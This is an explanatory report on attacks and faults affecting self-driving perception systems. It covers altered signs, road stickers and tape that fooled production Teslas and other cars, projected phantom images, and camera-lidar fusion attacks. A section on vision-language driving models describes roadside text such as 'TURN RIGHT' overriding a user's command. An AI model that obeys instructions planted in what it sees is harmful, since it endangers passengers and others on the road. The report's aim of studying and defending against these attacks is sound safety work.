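Gottschalk and colleagues show that measuring the correlation between two signals first does not reduce the testing needed to establish how often both fail together. If each signal fails once in 1,000 uses, the correlation has to be around 0.001 or less for multiplying their failure rates to give roughly the right joint rate. Demonstrating a correlation that low takes about three million paired tests, about as many as testing the pair directly for a joint failure rate of one in a million. Butler and Finelli at NASA made a similar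 argument about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace the experiments.

A company with a large fleet can run each channel separately on the same recordings and count how often both miss the same object, sorted by weather, lighting and type of road. Minor errors are common enough to compare this way, but to draw conclusions about serious errors, the company has to assume that they overlap to a similar degree.

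Serious failures are too rare to check directly whether they are independent. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours on average, 100,000 hours of recordings will contain about ten failures of each. If the channels share 5% of their failures, there is a 61% chance that the recordings contain no joint failure. If they share only one in 1,000, that chance is 99%. A test with no joint failures would therefore be weak evidence that both channels fail together once in ten million hours rather than once in 200,000.

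## Whether one misleading input can change what a production vehicle does

How often two signals fail together matters only if the car checks both before it acts. The 2017 stickers misled a classifier that was not connected to a car, so they did not show whether a misleading input would change what a vehicle does. Researchers have since altered signs, put stickers on roads and projected images in front of production vehicles. Some of these vehicles accelerated, braked or changed lane in response, while others did not react to alterations that had worked well in the laboratory.

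### The argument over detectors

Lu and colleagues raised the first serious objection in July 2017, arguing that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. In their experiments, reported in *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, a neural network read most of the pictures of an altered sign correctly.

The stop-sign team responded in December 2017 with examples designed to fool a detector. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* described a complete printed sign and small stickers for a real one. Evtimov and colleagues explained that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because detectors process the whole picture and can use the sign's surroundings. The Illinois group had also changed its emphasis, and three of its members published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that same month.

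*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), a fuller paper by the stop-sign team, reports that the YOLO detector missed a stop sign with stickers in 146 of 230 outdoor video frames (63.5%) and a sign covered by a full-size poster in 72.5%. Indoors, it missed each in about 85% of frames. The team also designed a patch to make YOLO detect a stop sign where there was none.

These percentages don't show whether a car would have stopped. YOLO found the stickered sign in 84 of the 230 outdoor frames. The car would have had time to brake if it was still far from the sign in those frames, but not if it was only a few metres away.

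In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether an attacker would bother with stickers, since someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over without knowing anything about neural networks. Wind also blows signs down, so a car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks them.

This is a good reason for carmakers not to rely on a sticker-proof classifier. But a missing sign also endangers human drivers, so someone is likely to report it. People can still read a sign with a few odd marks, so they may leave it alone for months. The argument also covers only hidden signs, because removing a sign cannot make a car brake for a pedestrian who isn't there.

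### Stickers, tape and projected images

In 2019 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, published tests on a Tesla Model S. The lab's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, gives the software version as 18.6.1. Stickers on the road caused the car to steer into the oncoming lane. The lab had full control of the Autopilot computer during its research, which made it easier to study how the software recognised lanes.

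This Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which Sophos News (2019) lists alongside cameras among the inputs to Autopilot at the time. But radar and ultrasound cannot detect painted lines or show which way traffic runs in an empty lane, so neither could have corrected the mistake, though a lane map could have. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, the lab concluded that cars on such roads need "reverse-lane recognition", the ability to tell that a lane is meant for oncoming traffic.

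Tesla replied that the scenario was not realistic and that it expected the driver to take over if the car failed to recognise a lane. An attentive driver makes a crash less likely, but the steering still followed the false marking.

The lab also used altered images to disrupt the automatic windscreen wipers. It took over the steering separately, through the messages that the car's computers send each other, so that attack is not evidence about perception. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* reported that Tesla had fixed the flaw that allowed the steering takeover.

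The security company McAfee published a simpler test in February 2020. It used a 2016 Model S and Model X, both with a camera system built around Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, which Tesla stopped using in 2016. McAfee first reproduced a sticker attack, which worked on these cars almost immediately. A short strip of black tape then made the camera read a 35-mile-an-hour sign as 85. The cruise control, which adjusted the car's speed to the signs the camera read, began to accelerate the car. According to The Register (2020), the driver took over and braked at about 50 miles an hour. A car needs roughly twice the distance to brake from 50 as from 35.

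No other signal prevented the acceleration, and if the car had any check on the speed limit it read, that check didn't work. Radar can show whether the road ahead is clear, but it can't read a speed limit sign. A stored speed limit would have exposed the error. So would a simple rule that flags a jump from 35 to 85 mph, since 85 is the highest limit posted anywhere in the United States.

The system McAfee tested was already old when the result was published. Mobileye's latest camera did not show the same weakness, according to Claims Journal (2020), and CBS News quoted McAfee's researchers as saying that the newest Teslas did not appear to read traffic signs. Tesla later reintroduced sign reading.

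In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues tested how advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) respond to images without any depth. They used a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot computer, hardware 2.5 and hardware 3, and a Mobileye 630, an add-on device that warns the driver but does not control the car. The Tesla braked when they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and it stopped in the middle of the road when a stop sign appeared for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard. The Mobileye issued false notifications about projected road signs. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) reports the same kind of false notification from a sign projected from a drone.

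The projected pedestrian is the most informative of these cases because the car braked even though it had a sensor that could have contradicted its cameras. Tesla kept radar in the Model X until 2022, and an image projected onto tarmac gives no radar echo of a person.

Braking for a pedestrian that the radar missed was not necessarily a bad choice. People reflect radio waves weakly, so a car that ignored every pedestrian its crude radar missed would also have hit some real people. A lidar would have measured a flat road, showing that no one was there. Nassi and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs only the camera. Four small networks check an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings before the car treats it as real.

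A misleading input can also reach the car through sensors other than a camera. The drone paper cites earlier work by Yan and colleagues, who made a Model S misjudge the distance to nearby obstacles by sending false signals to its ultrasonic sensors, radar and camera.

### Why a fooled detector may still lead to a normal stop

These product tests recorded how a vehicle or warning device responded. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) reviewed academic work on hiding stop signs and pedestrians and found that this work had usually tested only the detector. They set out to measure how often the published attacks would make a car drive over the stop line.

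The researchers chose the most effective published attack against each of four detectors, printed the altered signs at full size and stood them beside a real road. They filmed each sign with a phone from 45 metres to 4 metres away and measured how often the detectors found it in each of nine distance ranges. They then fed these detection rates into a driving simulator, where a car run by a complete set of tracking, planning and control software approached a stop sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

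None of the attacks caused a violation, although they hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average and the best of them hid it in 71%. They failed because a car doesn't need to detect a sign in every frame. Its tracking software keeps the sign on record for a while after the detector loses it. With the settings of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, the tracking software drops a sign only after six missed frames in a row.

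At 30 miles an hour, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the detector YOLO v3 still found one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames. If it misses each frame with a probability of 9.6%, independently of the others, the chance of missing any given six in a row is less than one in a million, so the car still has the sign on record when it reaches its braking point.

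The 71% figure is also much less impressive when compared with the 66% for an ordinary stop sign. Both figures are the share of frames in which the detector, YOLO v2, missed the sign, averaged over nine distance ranges, and it could not find either sign beyond 20 metres. Between ten and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The stickers made a real difference only within ten metres, and a car travelling at 25 miles an hour has to start braking before it gets that close.

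Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances at which losing the sign would prevent the car from stopping in time. The simulated car overran the line in about 70% of runs on average, with rates from 10% to 100% depending on the detector and the speed, although the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign rose by only about a third. One redesigned attack hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 62% of frames and made the car overrun the line in every run at 35 miles an hour, whereas the original attack on YOLO v2 hid it in 71% of frames and caused no overruns. The share of missed frames is therefore a poor predictor of what a car will do, and can overstate or understate the danger.

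The finding that the original attacks were harmless also depended on hard braking. A car travelling at 35 miles an hour needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but 36 metres if it brakes at 3.4. With gentler braking, it therefore has to detect the sign from farther away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. One of the original attacks caused no violations with hard braking, but with gentle braking it caused them in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of another driving system, Autoware.

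Pedestrians were easier to hide than stop signs. In simulation, an existing T-shirt design that hides its wearer from detectors led to collisions in 47% of runs, and a redesigned version led to collisions in 82%. But the paper gives no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so the car might have hit some of these pedestrians anyway.

All of these results come from simulations in which the attackers had full access to the detector and the car relied on its camera alone to find the sign or the pedestrian. Wang and colleagues suggested that checking the camera against lidar could make such attacks harder, and they proposed testing commercial systems next.

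### Four production cars and what they remembered

A year later, several members of the team took that step in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and drove them past altered signs on the roof of a car park. To protect the manufacturers, the paper lists five models without identifying the four tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, so one could do both.

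The team had no access to the cars' software, so they made each altered sign to fool a publicly available detector, then tested whether it also fooled the car. They used three published attacks and two such detectors on the signs that each car could read. This gave 30 combinations, and the team tested each one in three runs. In 28 combinations, the car showed the correct sign every time. In the other two, the same car did not show the stop sign in any of the three runs. The attacks' success rate was therefore under 7%, compared with an average of about 52% in the papers that introduced them.

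The two successful attacks worked every time against this car, which was unexpected because the original papers had reported that they carried over to an unfamiliar detector in only 19% and 46% of cases. The attack with the highest published rate, about 90%, fooled none of the four, even though its inventors had demonstrated it on an unnamed commercial vehicle. An attack's success against one product is therefore weak evidence that it will work against another.

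Three of the four cars also behaved as if a sign were still there after it had been hidden. With the car stationary, the researchers displayed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign within about three seconds.

This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has five independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding each time. Hiding a real sign requires the attack to succeed all five times, which happens in about 3% of approaches, while planting a false one requires only one success, which happens in about 97%. Averaging the success rate over frames would score both attacks at 50%.

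When Wang and colleagues recalculated the older attacks on this basis, the success rate of the attack from the 2017 sticker team fell from 57% to under 7%, even with full access to the detector. Against unfamiliar detectors, another attack succeeded 12% of the time at hiding a stop sign and 64% of the time at faking one. This is partly reassuring, since a false stop sign usually causes only a needless stop. A false speed-limit sign is more worrying, because a car that stores the limit could keep to the wrong speed long after the sign is out of view.

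The team suggests that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed on the road, but its results support this only weakly. The one car without a lasting memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that the attacks fooled had a memory. Memory can't help if the detector never finds the sign. Differences between the cars' detectors probably mattered at least as much.

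The cars that resisted the attacks apparently did so with a camera and software, without help from other types of sensor. At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States read signs with a camera. For 12 of those 13, including all those tested, the researchers found no evidence in manuals or on websites that the cars combined the camera with anything else. Maps could not have helped either, because the researchers had only just put the signs up on a roof.

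The 84 failures in 90 runs are much stronger evidence that the attacks seldom work than the result for any single combination, because three failures in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. The cars also drove at only five miles an hour, and they might do worse at normal speeds. At five miles an hour a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 miles an hour, which gives the camera far more chances to find the sign. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted every car sold by five brands after testing one model from each of four.

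The team recorded whether the sign appeared on the car's display but did not measure braking. In a car that only reminds its driver of signs, a failure means the driver gets no reminder. The consequences could be more serious in a car that stops for signs by itself, as Teslas can with the right software.

### Text that a driving model takes as an order

Printed words can now cause errors because some driving systems include vision-language models, which can read them. A conventional detector recognizes only a fixed list of signs, so it ignores a billboard that says "turn right". A language model trained to follow instructions may mistake text on a wall for an instruction from its user.

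*CHAI* (2025) tested printed signs designed to change the decisions of three systems: a drone choosing where to land in an emergency, an object-tracking system, and DriveLM, a research model for driving. The highest success rate across the tests was 93%, which is not an average for driving. Printed signs also reliably influenced the model's decisions in tests on a robotic vehicle.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a vision-language model on images from six cameras around a car, along with a user's command. The researchers had edited images of real street scenes to add text. When the command was "Drive ahead" and a roadside advertisement read "TURN RIGHT", the model planned a right turn. Having six cameras did not prevent the error, because the model read the words correctly but wrongly acted on them.

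The same model also made the opposite mistake when it was told to drive forward towards a "Road Closed" sign and planned to continue. Its designers therefore can't solve the problem by telling it to ignore all text, because it would then always ignore signs like this one. *CHAI* similarly says that filters that remove text are effective only in very restricted settings. A car has to obey a road worker holding a handwritten sign, even though an attacker could write one too.

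Both papers conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in its situation. The defence in the 2026 study compared text with the rest of the scene. In a simulated drone landing, it correctly rejected a misleading message because there were people on the rooftop. This comparison works if something visible contradicts the text. If the road to the right is empty, nothing in the picture shows that the car shouldn't turn, so the car would have to check the advertisement against its planned route.

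Neither experiment tested a production car, so neither shows that printed text has misdirected one. The risk is still relevant to production systems because Waymo's cars use hints from such a model. But misleading text would have to affect the hint, then the driving network, and then get past the validation layer. The research models had fewer such barriers, so a high success rate against them doesn't imply a similar rate against a Waymo.

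### The functions that have acted on one input

The experiments leave a short list of functions in real products that responded to a single misleading input.

| Function | Product | Response | Other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Tesla Model S, Autopilot software 18.6.1 | Steered into the oncoming lane because of stickers on the road | Radar and ultrasonic sensors, which cannot detect paint |
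| Cruise control | 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X with EyeQ3 | Accelerated after misreading a 35 sign as 85 | None that prevented the acceleration |
| Automatic braking | Tesla Model X, hardware 2.5 and 3 | Braked for a projected pedestrian and stopped for a sign in an advertisement | Radar, which should have detected no pedestrian |
| Driver warnings | Mobileye 630 | Announced projected road signs | None known |
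| Sign display | One of four cars from 2023–24 | Failed to show an altered stop sign | No evidence of any |

Tests have shown that one false image can change a production car's steering, acceleration or braking, so the common reply to the 2017 stickers, that no sensible car would act on one classifier's output, was wrong about cars that people were already driving. None of the cars tested was driverless, and the makers of these driver-assistance systems relied on the driver to correct mistakes. Every car in which the researchers measured a change in driving dates from 2020 or earlier.

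Adding radar or lidar could have directly exposed only one of these errors, the projected pedestrian. To catch the errors involving lane markings and speed limits, the vehicles needed a map, a memory of the previous limit or a rule about plausible speeds.

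## What happens when combined perception is attacked or loses a sensor

In tests on software that combines signals, some researchers fooled two sensors with a single object, and others changed the combined result by altering only one signal. These results count against an argument that defenders of fusion can make, that a driverless car with lidar would catch the error because an attacker would have to fool every sensor at once. Most of the tests on production cars did not address that argument, because the misled function relied on cameras alone, even when the car also carried radar.

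### One shape that both sensors missed

A sticker changes how an object looks to a camera but barely affects lidar. Shape affects both, because it determines where laser pulses reflect and what the camera records. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this to hide a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car by slightly altering the shape of each object's surface. The 105 people they surveyed generally found the altered cone no more suspicious than an ordinary one.

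The team tested perception software from Baidu's Apollo and from Autoware.AI, an open-source driving system. Both use late fusion with written rules. The team paired two lidar networks with two camera networks and digitally inserted the objects into 100 recorded road scenes. Each object was seven metres ahead of the car, about the braking distance at 25 miles an hour. The software detected every ordinary object, but it missed the altered cone and bench in every scene and the altered toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair of networks.

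Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object. No fusion rule can correct that error, because there are no detections of the object to combine. Ordinary wear is unlikely to have the same effect, since random changes of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes.

The physical evidence is more limited. Early in the project, the team drove a vehicle with a roof-mounted lidar around an altered, 3D-printed cube 75 centimetres wide. Apollo's lidar software detected an ordinary box of that size in 84 of 99 frames, but detected the altered cube in only one of 108. The researchers then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested camera and lidar together on a miniature road, using a cone at about one-seventh scale. Both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, although the software detected an ordinary cone at 19 of the 20.

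At full scale, those positions would be 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, too close for a car travelling at 25 miles an hour to stop. The miniature test therefore shows that a printed object can go undetected by both sensors, but not that it remains undetected while a car still has time to brake. The evidence for longer distances comes from digital tests with the object inserted into scenes at 5 to 35 metres, where the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on average.

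In a driving simulator, Apollo drove into the altered cone at 30 kilometres an hour in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. The team did not repeat this with a real car, citing cost and safety.

Adding radar would give an attacker a third network to fool, but it wouldn't rule out this kind of attack. Radar echoes also depend on shape, and Khan and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues (2024) used objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time and got past redundancy checks.

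Khan and colleagues' own simulation produced the opposite error. It combined false infrared light with false lidar returns so that both sensors appeared to confirm an object that did not exist. Defences that examine one sensor at a time did not detect it. The test was purely digital, so it does not show whether anyone could produce matching errors in a moving car's sensors at the right moment.

### False lidar returns that the camera seems to confirm

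Fusion does stop cruder attacks. An attacker's laser can create false points that a lidar-only system may mistake for a car. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated such points in front of several camera-lidar systems. Three of them generally accepted fewer than 5% of the false objects, because the camera showed nothing there. A fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

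The team then placed the false points in line with a real vehicle. A single camera measures an object's direction but not its distance, so its image cannot show whether the points belong to that vehicle or to something nearer or farther away.

A matching rule could accept the error. Suppose a real car is 25 metres ahead, and false returns make the lidar software draw a box of the same size directly behind it, at 32 metres. Projected onto the camera image, the false box is 25/32, or 78%, as wide and as high as the real car. If it lies wholly inside the camera's box, the overlap is 0.78 × 0.78, or about 0.61. A system with a matching threshold of 0.5 would accept the match and place the car seven metres too far away.

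One of the fusion systems made this kind of error in the experiment, detecting a car at 20 false points and missing the real car despite 238 genuine points at its location. Hallyburton and colleagues tested eight systems, three using only lidar and five combining it with a camera, and found all of them vulnerable. For real vehicles 15 to 40 metres away, the researchers could create a false object in nearly every case.

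That figure overstates how often one attempt would work. The researchers tried many combinations of point count and distance for each vehicle, and counted the vehicle as vulnerable if any of them succeeded. If each of 50 independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 92% of the time.

Repeated errors can still mislead software that tracks objects over time. In one simulated case, a tracker accepted eight of ten false detections over two seconds and predicted a collision about a second later. In another, false points made the car ahead appear to accelerate away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up. When the team ran Apollo on driving-simulator recordings they had altered, Apollo braked hard and stopped in its lane.

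Existing defences did little to help. One checks for lidar points that seem to pass through a solid object, and at least 92% of the successful attacks evaded it. Another rejected more than 60% of genuine objects. A second distance measurement, such as one from radar, would address the weakness more directly, but the team studied only lidar and camera-lidar systems.

The attacker needed to know the approximate position of a real vehicle and nothing about the car's software. But they would have to keep a laser aimed at a moving car's lidar. The researchers produced false points with real equipment while the lidar and the attacking device were stationary, and said nobody had fully demonstrated the attack on a moving car.

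### A misled camera can override a working lidar

A learned fusion network can miss an object when one signal is altered, even if the other still contains enough evidence to detect it. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested six published camera-lidar networks on recordings from real roads, altering only the camera images. When they placed a computed pattern on an object, the networks' average detection score for it fell from 0.728 to 0.156. Each network's average fell below 0.3, the threshold under which the researchers counted an object as missed. The networks still detected other objects about as well as before.

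The lidar data alone would usually have been good enough. On a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, one of the networks scores 0.679 with both sensors, a version trained only on lidar scores 0.649, and a camera-only version scores 0.227.

The lidar could not correct the error because a network mixes the sensors' values before it decides whether an object is there. In an invented example, a network multiplies a camera value by 0.4 and a lidar value by 0.6, adds the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is at least 0.3. If both values are 0.9, the total is 0.9. If the camera misses the pedestrian and its value is 0, the lidar still brings the total to 0.54. But values inside a network can be negative, and if the pattern pushes the camera value to −1, the total is 0.14 and the network misses the pedestrian.

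A late-fusion vote limits this damage, because fooling the camera removes only the camera's vote. But the two sensors then disagree, and Cheng and colleagues note that software could raise an alarm without being able to tell which sensor is right.

The team also tested a camera-only network. Its score fell by 90% with the pattern on the object, compared with an average of 79% for the fusion networks. Lidar therefore helped a little, but not enough for the fusion networks to keep detecting the object.

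The researchers then tested a pattern on the road instead, using a recorded scene in which the car was waiting at a traffic light. One fusion network's accuracy fell from 0.824 to 0.353 and another's from 0.886 to 0.553, while the rest barely changed. Both vulnerable networks merge camera and lidar features in a bird's-eye view, a common design, but two networks are too few to show that this design is the cause.

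The camera-only network scored 0.519 in that scene without the pattern and 0.514 with it. Under attack, one of the vulnerable fusion networks was still slightly more accurate than the camera-only network, but the other was much less accurate. A system with lidar can therefore perform worse under a particular attack than a different system without it.

For a physical test, the researchers used a camera on a tripod to photograph pedestrians on a closed road, arranging the scene to match recorded lidar data. They then replaced the front-camera images in 30 frames of that recording with the photographs. The pattern reduced the pedestrians' average score from 0.672 to 0.217. No vehicle used the system's output to drive in this test.

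### When the filter trusts a false position

A car also combines signals to work out where it is. It may use satellite positions, sensors that measure its own motion, and lidar data matched to a map. A common method is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the position and its uncertainty. *Drift with Devil* (2020) examines false satellite positions that such a filter came to rely on.

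The filter gives more weight to a new reading when its own estimate is less certain. Suppose a satellite position with an expected error of 0.3 metres is wrong by 1.2 metres, and the filter rejects any reading that differs from its estimate by more than three times the usual gap. If the filter's uncertainty is 0.1 metres, the false reading differs by 3.8 times the usual gap, so the filter rejects it.

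If poor data have raised the filter's uncertainty to 0.6 metres, the same false reading differs from its estimate by only 1.8 times the usual gap. The filter accepts the reading, gives it 80% of the weight and moves its estimate by 0.96 metres. Its uncertainty also falls to about 0.27 metres. If the lidar then supplies the correct position, accurate to 0.05 metres, the filter rejects it because it differs from the new estimate by about 3.5 times the usual gap.

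The numbers are invented, but they show how an outlier check can preserve an error. An attacker who uses this weakness does not have to interfere with the lidar, because the filter discards the lidar's correction.

### Faults without an attacker

Damaged, dirty and badly mounted sensors will probably affect more cars than attackers will. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) simulated 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of lidar fault in Apollo. The researchers ran 100 traffic scenarios for each fault, once with healthy sensors and repeatedly with different versions of the fault. They recorded a violation only if the car had completed the same scenario safely with healthy sensors, and they repeated the whole experiment ten times.

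Every lidar fault caused violations in at least half of the scenarios, while about half of the camera faults rarely caused any. The table shows averages over the ten runs for some comparable faults.

| Fault | Camera: scenarios with a violation, out of 100 | Lidar: scenarios with a violation, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of alignment | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted from its mounting position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
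| Rain, snow or dirt on the surface | 10.2 for rain, 22.6 for snow | 85.8 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Broken lens or lost laser beams | 34.2 | 60.8 |

Tian and colleagues counted crashes, running a red light, blocking another road user and failing to reach the destination, so these figures are not crash rates. Their software searched for the versions of each fault most likely to cause such failures, so a typical scratched lens or slightly loose lidar would presumably do less harm.

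The researchers attribute Apollo's tolerance of camera faults to its lidar. That is plausible, but they did not test a camera-only version, and a camera network may work well enough on a slightly dusty image without lidar.

Apollo is sensitive to lidar faults because it depends on lidar to locate objects. If the lidar turns sideways by two degrees, a car 50 metres ahead appears about 1.75 metres from its true position, or roughly half a lane. The lidar data still look normal, and the camera cannot measure distance precisely enough to replace them. Hallyburton and colleagues' attack exploited the same dependence with false lidar returns.

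The lidar could not correct errors about the colour of traffic lights either. When a colour fault gave the picture a reddish tint, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped. With a yellowish tint, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove through. The colour fault caused violations in about nine scenarios out of 100.

Tian and colleagues mostly tested one fault at a time because they considered simultaneous failures rare. They made exceptions for faults with a shared cause, such as strong light that overexposes the camera and floods the lidar's detectors. This combination greatly increased the number of violations.

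The team then took cases in which the simulated car had failed and repeated them on a real vehicle running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They partly covered the camera lens, moved the lidar and shone a bright light at both sensors. On average, 60% of the failures happened again with a covered lens, about 80% with a misplaced lidar and 92% with strong light. Many of the simulated failures can therefore happen on a real vehicle, but the tests did not measure how often they would arise in normal driving.

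### Correct data that arrive too late

Fusion can also fail when every sensor is accurate but one is slow. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured delays in Apollo and in Autoware's current software, and found that lidar detection was the bottleneck in both. Apollo's fusion software waits for a lidar scan before it adds camera and radar data, so a quick camera detection can't make the combined result arrive sooner. The version of Autoware tested detects obstacles with lidar alone.

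Software that handles ten lidar scans a second has 100 milliseconds for each, and it drops any scan that takes longer. Delays grow as the software detects more objects, so Pham and colleagues altered recorded scans to make it detect more. This increased the average delay by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the percentage of dropped scans by 9%. The dropped scans made the software's predictions of other road users' paths less accurate.

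A small average delay matters when the software is already near its time limit. If processing a scan normally takes 92 milliseconds, another 11.5 pushes it past the 100-millisecond limit, and the system loses the whole scan. At 15 metres per second, the car travels another 1.5 metres before the next one. Losing one scan is usually harmless because the tracker keeps earlier detections, but if several are lost in a row, the system could miss a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

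Ordinary test data may not reveal this problem, because it contains few crowded scenes. Apollo detected more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 recorded scans.

### Preparing for a lost sensor

If a sensor stops working altogether, the car has to rely on those that remain. Cheng and colleagues give accuracy scores for several networks trained on both cameras and lidar, or on only one of them. On the same accuracy scale as before, the versions trained only on lidar scored 1% to 13% lower than the fused ones, and those trained only on cameras scored 45% to 67% lower. These networks date from 2022, so the gap may have changed.

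A fused network that suddenly loses a sensor may do even worse than the single-sensor versions, because they had learned to work without the other sensor. Engineers can prepare a fused network for this by blanking out one sensor's data in some training examples, so that the network learns to use whatever remains. They can also train a separate single-sensor network and switch to it when they detect a fault, but this requires more computing and adds another system to test.

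Either method works best when the failure is obvious. A disconnected lidar supplies no data, so the software can detect the failure. If a bump turns the lidar by two degrees, it still supplies sharp, plausible data, and a network trained with blank inputs will not have learned to ignore it. The engineers would have to train the network on misaligned data as well, or have the software check the lidar's alignment while the car is driving.

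A fusion network that withstands random damage also won't necessarily withstand an attack. When Cheng and colleagues replaced randomly chosen camera pixels with noise, the networks lost much less accuracy than when they similarly disturbed the lidar points. Yet a pattern in the camera image designed to fool the network could make it miss a pedestrian whom the lidar had detected.

Training on attacked data and smoothing sensor data have both had limited success as defences. Cao and colleagues retrained a camera network with examples of altered objects, which reduced the attack's success rate in bench tests from 100% to 69%. Smoothing the sensor data reduced it to 66% for the cone without affecting detection of ordinary cones, but the researchers warned that attackers who know about smoothing can design around it.

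### How much harder fusion makes an attack

The experiments show that an attacker does not have to fool every sensor separately. But fusion can still be a useful defence if it makes attacks harder or less reliable.

Adding a camera made it harder to fool the system with false lidar returns. Placing a false object in an empty part of the road seldom worked, so the attacker needed a real vehicle in the right place and a laser in line with it, which rules out many locations. Hiding an object from both sensors was also harder than making a sticker, because Cao and colleagues needed full knowledge of the perception software. Objects designed for one pair of networks still fooled other pairs about 75% of the time, but the pairs were closely related and some shared a network.

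Fusion gave much less protection against the camera pattern. An attacker who can print a pattern for a camera-only car needs no extra equipment to use one against a car with lidar. The attacker still has to compute a suitable pattern. Cheng and colleagues did this with complete access to the six networks, which are all public, whereas companies such as Waymo keep their fusion software private.

That secrecy makes these results hard to apply to production robotaxis. Apollo is the closest to a commercial system, since Baidu has used it in public driving services, but the researchers tested released versions that may differ from the software in those services. In the nearest comparison, Wang and colleagues tested ordinary production cars and found that stickers designed on public detectors worked in only two of 30 combinations. Attacks designed on public fusion networks may fail just as often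 on a private one, but no test on a robotaxi has shown this.

A production car might have defences that the experiments left out, such as radar, a separate emergency brake or a validation layer. Cao and colleagues point out that emergency brakes sometimes fail and that a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. Still, an attack that defeats Apollo's camera and lidar networks might not defeat every safeguard in another car.

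As with altered stop signs, an attacker has simpler ways to cause damage. But human drivers would steer around an altered cone, so it could stay in place for hours while every car running the vulnerable software failed to detect it.

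## What the crash record says about camera-only driving

Simulations and staged attacks can show how a perception system fails, but not how often it fails on ordinary roads. For camera-only cars, the most detailed public record comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. The investigation covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), software Tesla sells to car owners. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary.

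### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD active. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. NHTSA found all four in the crash reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order.

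On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. This is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA counted nine crashes, still with one death, and planned to examine six more incidents. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars equipped with FSD, whether or not anything went wrong in them.

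NHTSA also changed its description of the problem. In 2024 it was investigating whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. It now alleges that Tesla's "degradation detection system" failed to detect when conditions such as fog had degraded the cameras' view, or warned the driver too late.

Tesla introduced its software for detecting impaired cameras in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further similar crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

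A warning at the last moment is of little use. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles an hour, needs about 109 metres to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in 3.6 seconds. If the alert comes only one second before impact, the car crashes before the driver touches the brake.

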